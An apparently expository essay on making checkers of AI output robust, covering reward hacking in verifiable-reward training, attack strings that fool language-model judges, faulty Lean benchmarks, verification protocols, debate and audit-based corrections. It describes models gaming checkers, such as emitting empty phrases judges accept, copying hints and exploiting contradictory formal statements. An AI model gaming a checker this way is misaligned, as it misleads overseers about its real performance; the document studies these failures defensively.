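Helff and colleagues tested existing models on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, GPT-5 nano gave an answer that passed only under the original names on 184 puzzles, and GPT-5 mini did so on 59 at its highest reasoning setting. Across all four levels, the full GPT-5 did so on four puzzles. GPT-5 mini did so more often with more computation, on no puzzles at the lowest setting, 32 at the middle one and 83 at the highest. Models trained without RLVR never did so, although the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

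In their training experiment, a gap between apparent and real success opened around step 250 under the label-only checker and reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point reward scale by step 500. Under the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

The renaming acts as a key if the checker chooses it at random after receiving the answer. Helff and colleagues require only that each old name corresponds to exactly one new name. A fixed renaming may be enough in training, where the model never sees the new names and could find them only by chance, but not against an adversary who has read the code and can list both sets of names.

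Suppose a puzzle has ten trains, five of them eastbound, and the checker shuffles the trains' existing names at random. An answer that relies only on these names picks the same set of names every time. After the shuffle, each of the C(10,5) = 252 possible sets of five is equally likely to be the eastbound one, so the answer passes with probability at most 1/252. With three independent shuffles, the probability falls to about 1 in 16 million. Long random names would give similar protection in a single test.

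For these puzzles, the checker can simply reject any rule that mentions a particular train or car, since a genuine rule never has to. This is simpler than renaming and needs no key. Renaming is more useful when the submission is a program, because it may be hard to tell from the code whether the result depends on names.

Renaming does not detect a rule that fits the wrong attributes. Suppose that of the two eastbound trains, one has a red car carrying three barrels and the other has a red car carrying a crate, while no westbound train has a red car or carries either load. The owner wants the rule "it has a red car", but an adversary can submit "it carries three barrels or a crate". That rule gives the right labels under every renaming but is wrong about a new eastbound train whose red car carries coal. The soundness error is therefore 1 if the owner wants a rule that works on new trains.

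Both checkers would accept such a rule, so the near-zero gap after training shows that the model stopped relying on names but not that it found the intended rules. The task in each puzzle is to find a minimal rule, which should exclude long lists of special cases, but both checkers test only whether the labels are right.

An owner who made the puzzle from a known rule could generate new trains after submission and see whether the answer labels them correctly. The original examples would then have to be enough to determine the rule. Otherwise the check would reject an honest solver who had found another rule that fits those examples equally well.

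### Language models as judges

When a fixed program can't recognise all the acceptable ways of writing an answer, developers often use a language model as a judge. It receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and outputs yes or no.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies language-model judges. The work began after a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing short introductory phrases, which the judge rewarded. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten nearly empty responses that a sound judge would reject, each consisting of a blank space, punctuation or a stock opening phrase.

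The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these responses on average across five question sets, and each judge's highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set. The last column gives their accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers that people have graded.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Worst case | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
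| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

These judges differ by about three percentage points in accuracy on ordinary answers, so their accuracy there is almost useless for predicting how they handle empty ones. All of the judges are more than a year old, and current models may do better.

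Zhao and colleagues hardened a judge, Master-RM-7B, by taking 20,000 model responses, keeping only the first sentence of each, labelling these as wrong and adding them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test responses was among the additions. Other remedies were less reliable. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions.

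Li, Wu and Liu (2025) showed in *AdvJudge-Zero* that ten responses are too few to establish that a judge is safe. An automatic search found hundreds more short strings that judges accept. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, at least one string from the relevant pool fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. This result is an upper bound, because the attacker gets many tries and the string replaces the whole response. When Li and colleagues added strings to a wrong solution, they fooled Omni-Judge 58.1% of the time on average, Llama-3.2-3B 27.5%, and the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23%.

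Master-RM also proved less robust against the larger pool. In Li and colleagues' tests, Zhao and colleagues' ten responses fooled it on at most 0.02% of questions, but the new strings fooled it on 2.3% to 9.6%, depending on the question set. The search had targeted other judges, so an attack aimed at Master-RM might fool it more often.

The two studies disagree about Omni-Judge. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted their ten responses 14.3% of the time on average, while Li and colleagues found that it almost never accepted them. A judge's measured acceptance rate evidently depends on the set-up as well as the model.

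Li and colleagues hardened judges by training them on strings from their pools, then tested each judge on strings found using other families of models. For Qwen3-30B, the share of questions on which some string worked fell from 98.3% to about 0.5%. For Omni-Judge, a training set balanced across nine types of string reduced the share from 30.4% to 10.0%, but an unbalanced sample of the pool left it at 32.3%. Hardening on known attacks can also make a judge worse, since training Omni-Judge on 50 strings, most of them from two types, raised the share to 99.9%.

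A new search directly against the hardened Omni-Judge found no strings that fooled it. But when Li and colleagues ran the search against two other models instead, they found strings that fooled the hardened Omni-Judge on 12.3% of questions. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no attack exists.

Hardening did help in training. Li and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems ten times with each version of the Qwen3-30B judge. The original accepted an average of 655 wrong answers among the 8,000 in each run, and the hardened one accepted 42. The study counted a run as a collapse if it passed 200 wrong acceptances. Five of the ten runs with the original judge collapsed, and none with the hardened judge did. Most of the wrong answers the original judge accepted were empty, though nobody had shown the model any attack strings. *From Accuracy to Robustness* likewise reports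 that a model in training discovered empty symbols and gibberish on its own, and that a judge fine-tuned for the job became more vulnerable over time.

### Why a judge with fixed weights has no key

When a language model is the judge, its weights and instructions are part of the checker's scheme, which the owner chooses once and uses for every submission. If the judge always gives its most likely verdict, it uses no randomness, so an adversary with a copy can try responses in private until one passes, and that response will pass again when submitted.

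Many judges sample their verdicts from the model's probabilities. This randomness isn't a useful key because it doesn't test the submission in any new way. If a judge accepts an empty answer 80% of the time, the adversary can submit one, and taking a majority of five independent verdicts raises the chance of acceptance to 94%. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, combining majority votes with step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

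Keeping the weights private makes the attack harder, but only in the way that hiding a cipher's design does. The owner can't easily replace the weights after a leak, and other models may share the scoring model's weaknesses. Li and colleagues used a Llama model with three billion parameters to find attack strings, then tried them on a scoring model with 70 billion. The strings raised the rate at which it gave bad answers high scores from 37.7% to 80.9%.

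An owner could secretly choose one of several judges. With nine judges, this adds at most 3.2 bits of secrecy, and a response that fools all nine passes whichever one the owner picks. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

### Why some errors matter more than others

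Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that exploitability matters more than the error rate is easiest to understand by starting with random errors. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, entirely at random. A wrong answer then earns an average reward of a and a right one earns 1 − b. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

Training compares each answer with others to the same problem, so it pushes the model towards right answers as long as J is positive. If the checker accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones, J is 0.2 and the model should still improve, but more slowly.

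One study in the survey reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, J was zero and the model learned nothing. But the formula isn't reliable for every model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

An exploitable error behaves differently because the model changes during training. The checker may accept very few wrong answers at first, but once the model finds a kind of wrong answer that always passes, it produces more of that kind. In Li and colleagues' tests with attack strings, a judge called general-verifier accepted fewer than 4% of wrong answers, yet all five training runs that used it collapsed. The judge accepted unfinished solutions that contained no answer, a weakness the attack strings hadn't tested.

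Occasional access to a better checker may not correct this. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with planted faults, using a trusted checker at every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay. To prevent a complete collapse, they had to use it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that triggered the fault.

The survey's conclusion applies to models that have to find a fault by trial and error. A rare fault may do no harm if the model never encounters it in training, but an owner who expects an adversary to read the code still needs a low soundness error.

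The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematics problems. Some of the Qwen models had probably been trained on the test questions. Given the first 60% of each question in a standard mathematics test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, so a higher score on it is weak evidence of the checker's quality.

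Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies for agent tasks, and Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained a model against their hardened checkers.

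## What an AI output checker would need

A checker of AI output would need to meet six conditions to withstand an adversary who has read its code. Each condition prevents a particular failure, and the owner can test for it.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | How the owner can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The submission can't affect the checker's code, tools or verdict | A program writes its own pass mark | Submit programs that try to do this |
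| The submitter hands over the work before the checker draws its tests | The adversary tailors the work to the tests | Record a hash of the submission before the draw and compare it afterwards |
| Passing implies what the owner wants | A sorting routine returns an empty list | Prove the implication, or pay attackers to look for exceptions |
| The test instances are fresh, unpredictable and too numerous to prepare for | A program looks up stored answers | Give attackers everything except the key |
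| The tests look like ordinary use, or the owner checks every use | A car limits its emissions only on a dynamometer | See whether attackers can tell tests from ordinary inputs |
| The owner limits the number of verdicts and what each one reveals | A submitter learns the tests by trying repeatedly | Count the verdicts and calculate the chance that a wrong submission gets through |

Some tasks have only a few of these requirements. A pair of factors proves that a number isn't prime, so a checker for such proofs needs isolation and a sound condition but no secret tests. The other requirements matter when the owner judges a system on a sample, because a single unmet requirement can then bring the soundness error close to 1.

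Most of the tests in the table can show that a condition fails but not that it holds, so the "robust" label in Zeng and colleagues' hardening study did not guarantee robustness. A proof that every output that passes has the wanted property is much better evidence than a failed attack, but few tasks allow such a proof.

### Formal proofs

Among AI outputs, formal proofs come closest to meeting the standard. Many developers have models write them in Lean, a programming language that includes a small proof-checking program called the kernel. The kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. Unless it has a bug or Lean's logic is inconsistent, it won't accept a proof of a false statement, so knowing how it works doesn't help an adversary get one accepted.

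The owner still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, an AI system called Aristotle proved the formal version of *Problem 124*, one of the open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version turned out to be weaker than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recounts this case and reports a search for similar faults in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to score theorem-proving models. Automatic checks on 13 versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems in all, produced 4,833 findings. The paper classes 398 of these as mechanically proven, meaning that software confirmed a fault such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Half of the 398 are unproved axioms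 in a single collection, ProverBench.

These counts don't give an error rate. The versions overlap, so the same fault can appear several times, and most of the other findings are warnings that may be false alarms. A typical warning concerns Lean's arithmetic, which defines division by zero as zero and stops subtraction of natural numbers at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If a translator writes "n − 5 + 5 = n" for natural numbers, the statement is false, because the left side is 5 when n = 2.

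Contradictory assumptions are more useful to an adversary. One CombiBench problem assumed that N was the smallest period of W, which the translator wrote as "no number below N is a period of W". Under the formal definition, 0 is always a period, so the assumption could never hold. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could "solve" the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

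Sometimes the original problem is wrong. In one from ProverBench, every whole-number solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy is supposed to satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. But x = 0 and y = 1 is a solution, and it gives √3, which isn't a power of 2 + √3. The problem has x and u swapped.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Pass rates fell when the researchers tested models on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired statements that were too weak.

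The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let a command called "apply?" report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Another command, "native_decide", relies on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have produced proofs of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that owners use a patched version, forbid such commands and list every axiom that a proof relies on. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) listed the axioms for every successful proof from three models. It found no use of Lean's placeholder for a missing proof in the proofs from two of the models, but notes that this check doesn't test a statement's meaning.

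Testing the meaning takes judgement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried language models on 92 problems, many with known errors. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Experts can make mistakes too. One of the audit's examples is a theorem about linear maps whose translation omits the requirement that a space be finite-dimensional. The audit calls this requirement essential, but the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses freely.

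*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, used two AI reviewers to check each of its 200 Lean statements. One compared the statement with its source clause by clause, while the other tried to prove or refute it by exploiting loopholes. After at most two rounds of repairs, both reviewers passed 139 statements and found only minor problems in the other 61. The second review is a good test because a proof that exploits a loophole is hard evidence of a fault. Agreement between AI reviewers is weaker evidence, since they may misread a source in the same way.

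People can do the comparison instead, though *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) limited it to the statements most likely to be mistranslated. An owner who writes and reviews a statement before asking for a proof has to do so only once, however many models try to prove it. The risk is greater if the AI system also writes the statement, because an adversary can then choose a weak one. Gupta and Joshi report that when one system translated its own answers into Lean and proved them, only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

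### A design for a numerical routine

Programs can meet most of the conditions if the owner has a trusted reference, or knows properties that only a correct program satisfies. Suppose an AI system writes a fast routine to predict a satellite's position from its starting position, its velocity and the time elapsed. The owner's trusted reference is a slow program that takes ten seconds per prediction. The owner will accept the routine's predictions if they are within ten metres of the reference's.

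The check could work as follows:

1. The owner publishes the whole procedure, including the range of orbits and how often each kind will come up.
2. The AI system hands over its code and every file the code needs. The owner records a hash of the package.
3. The owner draws 1,375 inputs from a cryptographic random number generator.
4. The routine runs on each input in a sandbox with no network, clock or memory of earlier calls. The reference and the comparison run on another machine, which receives only the predicted coordinates.
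5. The owner accepts the routine if every prediction is close enough, and reports only "accept" or "reject". A new submission gets new inputs.

A routine that is wrong on 1% of the input distribution passes with probability

0.99¹³⁷⁵ ≈ 0.000001,

or about once in a million tries. With up to a thousand submissions, the chance that at least one such routine gets through is at most about 0.1%. Each check takes 3.8 hours of computing for the reference.

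The checker should accept a prediction only if its error is at most ten metres, rather than reject it if its error is greater than ten metres. The two rules can give different results when a calculation fails. A computer then often returns the special value NaN ("not a number"), and testing whether NaN is greater or less than anything gives "false". Under the second rule, a routine that always returns NaN would therefore pass every test.

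The main gap in this design is rare errors.

| Share of inputs on which the routine is wrong | Chance of passing 1,375 tests | Tests needed for a one-in-a-million chance | Computing time for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1,375 | 3.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 25% | 13,809 | 38 hours |
| 0.01% | 87% | 138,149 | 16 days |

A routine with a secret trigger will almost certainly pass. The shares in the table also depend on the owner's input distribution. If the routine is wrong only for very high orbits, which make up 0.1% of the tests, it has a one in four chance of passing. It could still be wrong for half of next year's satellites if the company starts working with very high orbits.

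The tests also miss errors in the reference itself, as with the faulty leap-year rule, and they check only the coordinates that the routine returns. Outside the sandbox, the routine could still read private files or send data elsewhere, so the owner should keep it in an identical sandbox in normal use. This also makes it harder for the routine to detect that it is being tested.

The owner can reduce the risk from rare errors by running the reference before any important manoeuvre and on a random sample of everyday predictions. For some numerical problems, the owner can check every answer with little computation. For example, if a routine solves a set of linear equations, the owner can substitute the answer back into them.

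A second model could search for failures that random inputs miss. If it names an input on which the routine is wrong, the owner can confirm this by running the reference. But if it reports that the routine is correct, no test can confirm that. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how to train such a model when the reward pays an amount b for the unchecked verdict "correct" and r for a counterexample that the reference confirms. Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid before this training. A simple comparison of the expected payments suggests that the model will keep reporting bugs if

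pr > b.

For one small coding model, p was 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. In the experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, no training run above the threshold ended with the model nearly always choosing the unchecked verdict. But when the reward for bugs was too large, with pr at three times b, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

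The design works for accepting a finished routine but is too slow for training a model on the verdicts. To keep the total risk at one in a million over a million verdicts, the owner would need 2,750 fresh inputs for each verdict. Running the reference on all these inputs would take about 870 years on one machine.

### Open-ended text

No known condition that a program can check guarantees that an essay or a piece of medical advice is good. Developers often write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a language model judge whether each one is present.

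A better judge solves only part of the problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained on medical questions while a weak judge graded its answers against a rubric. Among the rubric items the judge newly credited, the share that the model didn't deserve rose from 39% to 65% during training. Under a strong judge, this share didn't rise. But when other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the model's answers from before this training on 78.4% of the questions. The model had apparently become better at satisfying the rubric but worse at answering. These judges were also language models, so their preferences don't establish which answers were better.

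### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to give an answer and then convince a checker that it is right. The owner starts with a function F that gives the correct answer to every input, and a checker V that questions the model. V must satisfy two conditions:

- Some honest prover can always convince V of the correct answer F(x).
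- For every input x and every wrong answer y, no prover can convince V with probability greater than s.

The second condition is that V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the soundness error. This bound holds for every input separately, even against provers with unlimited computing power that have read V's code. A model is β-self-proving if it convinces V with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s on inputs from that distribution.

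The β guarantee holds only on average, so the model may fail to prove its answers on some inputs, including ones that an adversary chooses. On those inputs, the owner has no answer to use but seldom accepts a wrong one.

As a demonstration, Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. One possible proof for 84 and 30 is that 6 divides both and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The checker has to do only a few multiplications.

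Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In the first, the model learns to imitate recorded conversations that ended with the checker accepting. The owner can get these from an existing honest prover, or sometimes by choosing a proof first and constructing a problem to fit it. In the second, the model generates its own conversations with the checker, and training reinforces those that end in acceptance. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Training on a sound checker's verdicts is much safer than training on those of a test suite that misses some errors, because each wrong answer has at most an s chance of being rewarded. But s must be very small if there will be millions of verdicts.

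Self-proving models don't make new kinds of output checkable. Someone must still define the correct answer, write the checker and prove that s is small. This is possible for many mathematical problems but not for judging the quality of an essay.

Other researchers have tried to train the checker too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) set a learned prover against a learned checker to make answers more reliable, even if the result was not mathematically sound. *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes no claim of formal soundness for a language model that questions another, because a model near the limit of its ability can miss errors. More rounds of questions reduce this risk only if the checker has a fair chance of finding the error in each round, so they don't help with errors it consistently misses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly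 notes that earlier guarantees for human checkers assumed an idealised person and independent rounds.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers before a weaker judge, usually a person. Suppose one system claims that every clause in a long contract is acceptable. The other objects to clause 412, and the judge needs to read only that clause. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018.

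Debate is attractive because it can use human judgement. Ordinary interactive proofs such as sum-check need an exact mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for a lawyer's opinion of a clause. Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings are unknown. (This is unrelated to the test oracle that software testers use.)

But according to Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, the method needs both systems to have the right incentives and equal ability, and one of them to be truthful. If both prefer to hide the bad clause, the judge never hears about it. Debate also assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true. A dishonest system can sometimes build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

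Chen and colleagues show that a single untrusted system can prove its answer to a computation that depends on human judgements, provided the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the judgements never changes the result. An earlier result shows that this can't work in general, because if the answer depends on every judgement being right, the checker must confirm them all. In the most efficient version, the checker needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε, and the guarantee holds against provers with limited computing power. As in the storage protocols, the prover commits to its answers and the checker then confirms a few of them.

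Some questions are naturally robust. If 97% of a contract's clauses are well written and the owner needs 90%, a few errors won't change the result. But Chen and colleagues also use the example of a contract in which every passage must be correct, which isn't robust because one bad passage changes the answer. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking a majority. Suppose the owner asks three lawyers about each of 1,000 passages. Changing two of the 3,000 answers can still reverse the result, so ε must be below 1 in 1,500. The checker would then need at least about 1,500 judgements (ignoring constant factors), more than the 1,000 needed for one lawyer to judge every passage.

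Their other method makes no assumption about the computation, but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put in this form, but no one knows how to do this for a person's judgement. Both methods, like debate, treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If a persuasive passage misleads the lawyers, the protocol proves only that they would approve it.

### What a checker's record can't reveal

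*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, an owner who trains a model on an imperfect checker can't find the checker's mistakes by studying the training data unless they have some other information about correctness.

A rising reward is weak evidence that a model's answers are improving. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of the answers at first, and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are both accepted and right. Later it accepts 90%, and 60% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by half, but the share of answers that are both accepted and right has fallen to 36%.

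In the theorem, the owner has a generous record that includes every problem, answer and verdict, the model's weights and each training update. The checker stays the same throughout. Moya and colleagues also assume that it never rejects a correct answer, so the only uncertainty is which accepted answers are wrong.

The proof compares two possible worlds with the same problems, starting model, checker and training method, but only one has accepted answers that are wrong. Training uses the checker's verdicts, not whether an answer is actually right, so any given record is equally likely in both worlds. An alarm that goes off for 30% of the records in the world with errors therefore also goes off for 30% in the world without them.

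The same argument shows that the owner can't tell from the record which accepted answers are wrong, even if they know that some are. Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of answer, A and B, and only one kind is right. A method that favours B over A helps if B is right and does harm if A is. So no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of right ones.

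Some errors are still easy to spot. If the record shows that the checker accepted a blank page as a proof, anyone can see the mistake, but only by using their own knowledge of what a proof is, which the record doesn't contain. The theorem allows for every possible standard of correctness, including absurd ones under which a blank page is right. An owner who can rule some of these out has information from outside the record, and a monitoring program that flags blank answers has the same information built in.

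### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues propose getting the missing information from audits, which check whether particular accepted answers are correct. Their method finds the change to the model's weights that would most reduce the probability of the wrong answers found in audits. It then removes the part of this change that would affect how fast the acceptance rate is rising, and adds the rest to the normal training step. If no correct answers are rejected, making accepted wrong answers less likely at a given acceptance rate makes correct answers more likely.

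They prove that this works at a given moment in training if the audits cover every wrong answer that the model might produce and the checker would accept, and if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. If the correction stays strong enough, the share of accepted answers that are wrong also stays below a bound that falls over time towards a fixed level. The proof assumes exact, continuous updates, but real training takes finite steps based on samples.

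They tested the method on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each problem came with a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After normal training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the owner audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when the owner audited a random quarter of them.

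The result for a quarter is encouraging because the theorem requires full coverage. But it may owe a lot to the task. All the cheating took the same form, so the training procedure could use each audited case to correct the rest. Random audits could do much less against faults that differ from problem to problem, like those in the leaky Python tests. In one study reported by Gupta and Joshi, models trained on their own majority answers. Supplying true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random.

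Audits are useful when the owner has a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones but finds it too slow or expensive to apply to every output. The satellite company has a reference that is too slow to use on every prediction, and a hospital can compare a few typed records with the originals. In those cases, audits use a small number of reliable judgements to help check much more work. It is therefore a weak objection in those cases that an owner who had such a standard could use it as the checker.

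For open-ended text the objection is much stronger, because the auditor may make the same mistakes as the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on the verdicts of a reasoning model. Its answers also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their standard, and it won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark. Human labels have errors too. In another study in the survey, 62% of a sample of database questions had annotation mistakes.

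Some auditor error is tolerable if it is random. Suppose auditors overlook one wrong answer in five. After 300 audits that find no errors, the rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.25% on the share of accepted answers that are wrong, instead of the 1% it would give if auditors caught every error. The calculation fails if an adversary knows which errors auditors tend to miss and makes only those. The owner can plant known errors and measure how many the auditors catch, but the result applies only to errors like the planted ones.
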